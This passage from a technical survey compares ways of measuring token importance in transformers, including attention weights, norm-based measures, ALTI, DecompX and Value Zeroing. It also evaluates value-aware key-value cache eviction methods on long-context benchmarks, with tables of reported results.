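Norms agree with the gradients better than weights do, and using the actual size of the residual works better than assuming it contributes half. Combining layers also matters, since on SST-2 the GlobEnc scores from the last layer alone reach only 0.41.

Adding only the first normalization eliminates the whole gain, even though it makes the description of the layer more complete. Modarressi and colleagues found that both normalizations in a layer have a few extreme values in $\gamma$, and that the second tends to shrink the coordinates that the first enlarges. A measure that stops between the two therefore gives those coordinates far too much influence. So a more complete decomposition isn't necessarily more accurate, and a measure should stop where such effects have balanced out.

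These correlations measure agreement with another attribution method, which can itself be wrong. The norm-based measures are much faster to compute, though. Gradient maps between all pairs of tokens, layer by layer, took about two hours for 256 sentences, while all the weight- and norm-based measures together took five seconds.

Ferrando and colleagues also combined ALTI by rollout, but they tested it with comprehensiveness, which measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops when the highest-ranked words are deleted. They averaged the drop over several proportions, up to 50% of the words. A larger drop is better. They used three sentiment datasets and a grammatical task in which BERT chooses between a singular and a plural verb. The table gives the results for BERT. Integrated gradients, the best gradient method on average, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input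 to the real one.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of raw weights | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.108 |
| Norms, residual and first normalization | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.082 | 0.273 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.118 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 | 0.315 |
| ALTI with Euclidean lengths | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.212 | 0.374 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 | 0.372 |

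(For ALTI on Yelp, the paper gives 0.255 in one place and 0.221 in another. Either figure is the highest in the column.)

ALTI scores best or within 0.002 of the best on every dataset. The comparison with plain norms is less fair than it looks, because that measure includes the first normalization but not the second, a combination that did badly in the GlobEnc experiment. GlobEnc is a better representative of norms, and ALTI still clearly beats it. GlobEnc agrees closely with one gradient method, but on three of the four datasets it is worse than another, integrated gradients, at finding the words that matter.

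ALTI stops at the last layer's token vector and leaves out the classifier that turns this vector into a prediction, a limitation that the deletion test doesn't reveal. For a film review with both praise and criticism, ALTI therefore gives one set of scores, which doesn't show which words support "positive" and which support "negative".

Ferrando and colleagues also compared ten copies of BERT trained from different random seeds and found that ALTI's rankings were more similar across copies than those of gradient methods. This is weaker evidence, because a measure that always ranked the same kinds of words highest would produce similar rankings regardless of what the models computed.

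### Outlier coordinates and other norms

The extreme values in $\gamma$ are a problem particularly for Euclidean norms, because squaring gives large coordinates extra influence. For example, a vector with 10 in one coordinate and 0 in 49 others has a Euclidean length of 10, while a vector with 1 in all 50 has a length of 7.1. Measured by the sum of absolute values, the lengths are 10 and 50, so the second vector is longer.

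This is the other reason ALTI uses the sum of absolute values. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the sum gave a higher comprehensiveness score than Euclidean lengths. The gains were small for BERT and larger for RoBERTa, where the score on IMDb rose from 0.203 to 0.266. ALTI keeps most of its lead over plain norms when it uses Euclidean lengths, so that lead must come mainly from the comparison with the output.

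When ALTI used the sum of absolute values, adding the second normalization made almost no difference, whereas it was essential for GlobEnc. This may be because the sum of absolute values is less sensitive to a few huge coordinates, although the comparison with the output may also contribute.

Neither norm accounts for whether later parts of the model use a coordinate. The heads that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues studied respond weakly to massive coordinates, yet a Euclidean norm would give those coordinates the most weight. The sum of absolute values reduces their influence, but by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on how the model uses them.

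### Feed-forward blocks

Feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of a layer's parameters. Mickus and colleagues found that these blocks' signed share of a token's vector is 0.4 or more in most layers of BERT-base, while attention's share never averages above 0.3. A feed-forward block receives a vector that already mixes contributions from several tokens, and it can strengthen some contributions and weaken others.

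The difficulty arises because the activation function *g* is not linear. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron receives +3 from one token and −2 from another, its output is *g*(1) = 1, but applying *g* to each contribution separately gives a total of *g*(3) + *g*(−2) = 3. Treating the block as linear would be inaccurate because Mickus and colleagues found that the best linear fit fails to explain 30% to 60% of the variance in BERT-base, depending on the layer.

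For their 2023 study, Kobayashi and colleagues used integrated gradients for this one step. If the contributions to a neuron are $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ and their sum is *S*, the method scales all of them up from zero together and adds up the gradients on the way. For an activation with *g*(0) = 0, the integral has a simple result:

$$a_j \int_0^1 g'(tS)\,dt = a_j\,\frac{g(S)}{S}$$

Every contribution is multiplied by the same factor, and the results add up to exactly *g*(*S*). In the example, the factor is 1, so the two tokens get +3 and −2.

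The total is exact, but the division between tokens is still a convention. Suppose the neuron instead receives +2 and −3. The sum is −1, so the output is 0 and both tokens get a contribution of 0. Yet the neuron would have been active without the second token, so the method misses that token's effect. BERT uses a smooth version of ReLU, so the contributions in such a case are small instead of zero.

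Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to eleven BERT and RoBERTa models and two small decoders, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and Meta's OPT (125 million). They measured how much each step changed the map of contributions as one minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after it, so 0 means the order of the contributions stayed the same. Averaged over layers, the feed-forward network changed the maps by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, while normalization changed them by 0.27 in BERT-base and 0.38 in GPT-2.

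The pairs of tokens that gained most were often pieces of the same word or words in a fixed expression. In GPT-2, for example, one block strengthened the contribution of "rather" to "than". Simple co-occurrence doesn't explain the gains, since its rank correlation with them in BERT-base was only 0.06 to 0.14. The classification into types is less certain, because one researcher labelled the top 50 pairs in each layer by hand.

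The next steps undo much of the change. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward network is more than twice as long as the network's output, so it dominates their sum. The next normalization also shrinks the coordinates in which the network's output is largest. When the researchers ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest $\gamma$ (about 8 of 768 in BERT-base), the average change fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in that model and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

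They interpret these coordinates as flags for possible changes, which normalization then removes, and see the cancellation as a sign of redundancy in the transformer. But they measured contributions by Euclidean norms, which give outliers the most influence, so much of the change may be an artifact of the measure. Repeating the analysis with the sum of absolute values would help distinguish the two explanations.

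### Following the vectors to the prediction

Rollout turns the contributions into positive shares before combining the layers, so a token's effects along different paths can only add up, even with better norms within each layer. Suppose one word raises a coordinate of the final vector by 0.5 through one intermediate token and lowers it by 0.5 through another. The effects cancel, but rollout adds both paths to the word's share.

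Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping a separate vector for each input token through all the layers, so contributions from the same token can cancel wherever they meet. At the end, the classifier turns each vector into a number for each class, so the method doesn't need a norm. Unlike ALTI, DecompX can therefore show that a token counts for one class and against another. Modarressi and colleagues report that it consistently did better than gradient-based and earlier vector-based methods in standard faithfulness tests on several datasets.

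Activation functions remain the difficult step. DecompX and the method of Kobayashi and colleagues, which uses integrated gradients, both multiply all the contributions to a neuron by one factor. This amounts to replacing the activation with a straight line through zero for that input. The two methods therefore differ less than Kobayashi and colleagues suggest when they describe DecompX's treatment as a coarse linear approximation and present their own as exact.

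Measuring each token's contribution to the prediction avoids having to choose a norm, but the contributions still depend on the choice of origin for the value vectors. If a classifier returned the output of the running example unchanged, the tokens would contribute 0, +0.15 and −0.05 with the original values. With the shifted values, they would contribute +0.80, +0.30 and 0, and the bias would contribute −1. Dividing the biases among the tokens would make the token contributions add up to the prediction, but each token's contribution would then depend on how the biases were divided.

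## How the corrected measures perform when tested by intervention and in use

A fair test of an importance measure removes or alters the token the measure ranks highest and checks whether the output changes as much as the score implies. It then repeats this with raw attention weights on the same model and text.

As with attention sinks, the outcome depends on whether the test zeroes the token's value vector or deletes the token before the softmax, which also hands its weight to the other tokens. Zeroing changes the head's output by exactly the norm of the contribution. *DropKV* (2026), which is about saving memory in language models, gives the exact change in the output when token *j* is deleted:

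$$\Delta_j = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{ij}}\,\big(y_i - f(x_j)\big)$$

What counts here is how far the token's vector lies from the output, not from zero. The running example shows the difference.

| Token | Attention weight | Norm of contribution | Change if value is zeroed | Change if token is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

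Norms perfectly predict the effect of zeroing, so a zeroing test favours them. For deletion, norms rank the most influential token last while raw weights rank the tokens correctly, so a deletion test can favour raw weights when a head has an attention sink.

### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes Value Zeroing, which measures how much token *i* draws on token *j* within one layer. The method sets token *j*'s value vectors to zero in every head, leaves the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged, and recomputes the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward block. The score is the cosine distance between token *i*'s new vector and its original one.

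Zeroing a token's value vector changes the attention output by the same vector whose length Kobayashi and colleagues measure. Value Zeroing measures the effect of that change on the layer's output, which requires recomputing the layer once for every token zeroed.

The researchers tested it on 4,276 sentences in which one word determines which form is grammatical, using half for fine-tuning and half for testing. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", for example, BERT has to prefer "do" to "does", and only "pictures" shows that "do" is correct. BERT-base chose correctly 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% afterwards, so it must usually use the decisive word.

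Raw attention weights gave the decisive words lower scores than random scoring did. Norm-based scores did much better, and Value Zeroing gave these words the highest scores across the layers. These results show agreement with what a linguist would expect, but they are not yet evidence of faithfulness.

Two further tests checked the measures against the model itself. In the first, the researchers trained a classifier to predict, from each layer's vector for the blank, whether the decisive word was singular or plural. They then checked whether each measure gave that word a high score in the layers where the classifier did well. In the second, they replaced each word in turn with a marker for unknown words, recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell, and compared these drops with each measure's scores, combined over all layers by rollout. The table gives the rank correlations,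 with the figure for the fine-tuned model second.

| Measure | With the classifier's success | With the drop in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.10, 0.08 | −0.10, −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.19, 0.14 |
| Norms and residual | −0.35, −0.24 | 0.03, −0.05 |
| Norms, residual and first normalization | 0.12, 0.17 | −0.08, −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01, −0.12 | −0.01, −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01, −0.12 | 0.17, 0.19 |
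| Value Zeroing | 0.65, 0.64 | 0.26, 0.31 |

(The identical classifier figures for GlobEnc and ALTI may be a copying error.)

The drop in probability is the better evidence because it comes from changing the input, while the classifier correlations compare only about a dozen layers. Raw weights have no useful relation to the drop. Norms have a weak one, and Value Zeroing has the strongest, though at 0.31 the agreement is still loose. Some disagreement is unavoidable because replacing a word also changes the queries and keys in every layer, and Value Zeroing does not change them.

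For one sentence in the fine-tuned model, replacing "pictures" removed 0.99 of the correct verb's probability. Value Zeroing ranked "pictures" highest, whereas the attention-based scores concentrated on CLS.

Including the residual connection greatly improved the agreement between norms and gradients in the GlobEnc experiment, but here it removes nearly all of the norms' agreement with the intervention. The researchers object to measures in which the residual dominates, because the vector it carries is not purely the token's own. Their tests use short sentences with a single decisive word, so they don't show how the measures compare when a prediction depends on several passages.

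### Deleting tokens to save memory

Long texts provide a different kind of test. A decoder's key-value cache grows with every token, so many systems score the stored tokens and delete the lowest-scoring ones. H2O scores each token by all the attention it has received so far, while Scissorhands counts only the attention from recent tokens.

Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiplied these sums by the length of the token's value vector:

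$$I_k = S_k\,\|v_k\|_1$$

Here $S_k$ is the accumulated attention, and the length is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Euclidean length did slightly worse, averaging 27.7 instead of 28.0 on four question-answering tasks. The experiments used two models with 7 billion parameters on the 16 English tasks of LongBench, a collection of long-text tests, with a cache half the length of the prompt. The scores in the table are averages over the 16 tasks.

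| Model | Full cache | H2O | H2O with value norms | Scissorhands | Scissorhands with value norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 32.7 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k | 31.8 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

Using value norms improved scores on 12 to 14 of the 16 tasks, depending on the model and the method. In LLaMA2 with H2O, scores on the other four tasks fell by less than 0.4 points. In Vicuna with H2O, about two thirds of the average gain came from two question-answering tasks.

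Some of the gain in this comparison could come from a rule that H2O and Scissorhands did not have. Attention sinks have short value vectors, so the new score would often delete them, and Guo and colleagues knew that deleting them damages the model by shifting the attention weights of the remaining tokens. They therefore always kept the first 20 tokens in LLaMA2 and the first 40 in Vicuna. H2O and Scissorhands would usually keep the sinks anyway because of their large weights, but the rule also protects the other opening tokens, which may contain instructions.

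### Why the largest weights still need protection

The running example shows why a rule like this is necessary. Suppose the cache has room for two of the three tokens.

| Tokens kept | Total weight kept | New output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (largest weights) | 0.95 | 0.16 | +0.06 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.85 | −0.06 | −0.16 |
| 2 and 3 (largest norms) | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.40 |

Keeping the largest contributions is the worst choice. Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CriticalKV*, derive a limit on the damage that explains this. With $\sigma$ for the total weight of the kept tokens and *C* for the sum of all weighted norms,

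$$\|y_i - \hat y_i\|_1 \;\le\; C - \Big(2 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big)\sum_{j\ \text{kept}} \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|_1$$

Keeping larger contributions lowers the limit if the kept tokens hold more than half of the weight, because the factor in brackets is then positive. If they hold less than half, the factor is negative and larger contributions raise the limit.

The method therefore fills the cache in two stages. The first keeps the tokens with the largest attention weights, and the second keeps the remaining tokens with the largest weight times norm. The first stage fills half of the cache according to the paper's text but a quarter according to its algorithm. In the example, the first stage keeps token 1 and the second keeps token 2, which is the best choice.

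Feng and colleagues added this selection to three existing deletion methods in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B. With the cache at 40% of its full size, it reduced the loss in task scores by more than half on average over 29 datasets. It also reduced the change in attention output in over 92% of the Llama model's heads. They deleted tokens before the model had seen the question, which is harder than deleting them afterwards.

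Value norms did not help Llama-3.1-8B in every method. *KVCompose* (2025) multiplied each attention weight by the value norm, measured either before or after the output projection. On a 10% sample of a retrieval benchmark, this produced modest gains for Qwen models in some settings but clearly lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy. The researchers went back to raw weights, even though they had found value norms that differed by a factor of nearly 100. Llama's accuracy may have dropped because the score does not protect heavily weighted tokens with short value vectors, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

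*AhaKV* (2025) reports that value norms change abruptly from one token to the next, so using them directly can break up continuous text. Its method therefore averages the norms of neighbouring tokens before multiplying.

Raw weights also have mathematical support. *ForesightKV* (2026) shows that if no value vector is longer than *C* and the deleted tokens hold a total weight of $\epsilon$, the output changes by at most $2C\epsilon$. Deleting tokens with little weight is therefore safe regardless of their value vectors, provided none is extremely long. The guarantee is weak when the longest vector is 100 times as long as a typical one, and it weakens further as the cache shrinks and $\epsilon$ grows.

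### How much the value vectors add

Deletion methods usually differ in several respects, such as how much of the cache each layer gets. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, isolated the effect of value vectors by changing only the ranking. They started from SnapKV, which scores the prompt's tokens by the attention they receive from the last part of the prompt, and replaced its scores with an estimate of how much deleting a block of tokens would change the output. The estimate has the same form as the formula in *DropKV*, applied to blocks and squared.

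The comparison of the two rankings covered 16 LongBench tasks, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and caches of 5% and 10%, for a total of 96 combinations. The value-aware ranking improved 58.3% of them, with an average gain of 0.20 percentage points. SnapKV had lost 1.79 points compared with the full cache, so the change recovered about a ninth of the loss, far less than the improvement in *CriticalKV*. The smaller caches and the scoring by blocks may explain part of the difference.

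The average includes both gains and losses. In the 62 combinations where SnapKV did worse than the full cache, the new ranking raised scores by 0.54 points on average, while in the other 34 it lowered them by 0.44. Chance exaggerates this contrast, because an unluckily low SnapKV score both puts a combination in the first group and leaves more room for improvement. When Zhang and colleagues used separate halves of the data for grouping and measuring, the differences shrank to +0.32 and −0.20. The new ranking also tended to do worse on tasks whose evidence is spread over connected parts, where keeping one part without the others helps little.

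Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, tested how well different scores rank sets of tokens by the effect of deleting them. They deleted many sets of tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. SnapKV's attention scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual change. CAOTE, a value-aware method that estimates the change in the attention output, reached 0.53.

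Their own score reached 0.77. It starts from the same change in attention output, sums it over heads and layers, and estimates the effect on the predicted probabilities, ignoring how later layers would react. So including the value vectors helped a little, and estimating their effect on the prediction helped considerably more. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since they designed it to estimate exactly the quantity they measured.

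The table gives task scores for the same model. RULER is a retrieval benchmark, here with texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Test | Share deleted | SnapKV | CAOTE | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench (full cache: 47.3) | 10% | 45.8 | 46.3 | 46.6 |
| LongBench | 50% | 43.4 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| LongBench | 90% | 29.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| RULER (full cache: 75.0) | 10% | 74.0 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
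| RULER | 50% | 64.1 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| RULER | 90% | 28.8 | 40.6 | 52.5 |

Raw attention weights do almost as well as the value-aware scores when only 10% of the cache is removed. The gap is large when 90% is removed, but value vectors may not account for all of that gap, because SnapKV and CAOTE each kept their own rules for protecting tokens and dividing up the cache.

A method based on attention weights can even beat a value-aware score if it also corrects for another problem, such as repetition. *R-KV* (2025) scores tokens by their attention weights and penalizes those that repeat information other tokens already hold. Hwang and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, reducing the cache for generated text to a twelfth of its full size. With answers of up to 8,192 tokens, R-KV solved 79.2% of the problems in the MATH500 set, compared with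 65.2% for the value-aware CAOTE, 58.8% for SnapKV and 84.2% for the full cache. Hwang and colleagues' own score, which uses value vectors and has no special rule for repetition, did slightly better than R-KV, at 80.4%.

### Why a useful score can be a poor explanation

Cache deletion tests how useful a measure is more than how well it explains the model's answer, partly because text can be redundant. If a fact appears twice, both occurrences may contribute to the answer, yet either one can be deleted without harming it. A good deletion score should rank one of them low, but an explanation that did so would misdescribe how the model produced its answer.

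Deletion also requires the system to predict which tokens later queries will need, whereas an explanation is about an output the model has already computed. A score could describe that past calculation exactly and still be a poor predictor of which tokens will be needed later.

The third difference is that task scores measure whether an answer is correct, not whether deleting tokens changed it. In 34 of the 96 combinations that Zhang and colleagues tested, SnapKV did at least as well as the full cache while keeping at most a tenth of the tokens. Removing a token that misled the model can raise the model's score, even though that token helped cause the original answer. Comparing next-token probabilities before and after deletion avoids this problem, because any change from the original probabilities counts as a loss.

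### Concepts, sources and the missing test of effective attention

People also use attention to locate a concept in an image or to find the part of a text that a model relied on. Eggen and colleagues do this for BERT and for a vision transformer, which treats small patches of an image as tokens. Their method computes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each attention weight, sets negative gradients to zero, and multiplies each weight by its resulting gradient.

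This makes the method value-aware, even though it looks like a correction based on gradients alone. By the same rule that explained the small gradients for SEP, the product is

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial y_i}\cdot \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

It measures how far the token's contribution points in the direction that raises the class's score. If that score were the output of the running example, token 2 would get 0.15 and the other two would get 0. The researchers include attention weights alone among their baselines, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of the value vectors, because the gradient also carries information about all the later layers. A cleaner test would compare maps of weights with maps of weighted value vectors in one frozen model, and then remove the image patches that each map highlights.

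For text, *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses Value Zeroing to find which of several context cues shaped a model's representation of a word. Tracing a long answer to its source passage would need the same kind of check on a larger scale. If deleting the highest-scoring passage leaves the answer unchanged, either the measure scored the wrong passage highest or the information also appears elsewhere in the text.

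These comparisons all leave out effective attention. Brunner et al. studied it in BERT-base, as did Sun and Marasović, and Naim and Asher tested their variant on small recurrent classifiers. None of these experiments shows how well effective attention predicts the effect of an intervention in a large decoder.

Effective attention would probably have the same problem with deletion as norms do, because it also tends to give little weight to a sink with a short value vector. In the running example, token 1 has an effective weight of 0, but deleting it changes the output more than deleting either of the other tokens. A cache that used effective attention would therefore probably need a separate rule to protect the sink.
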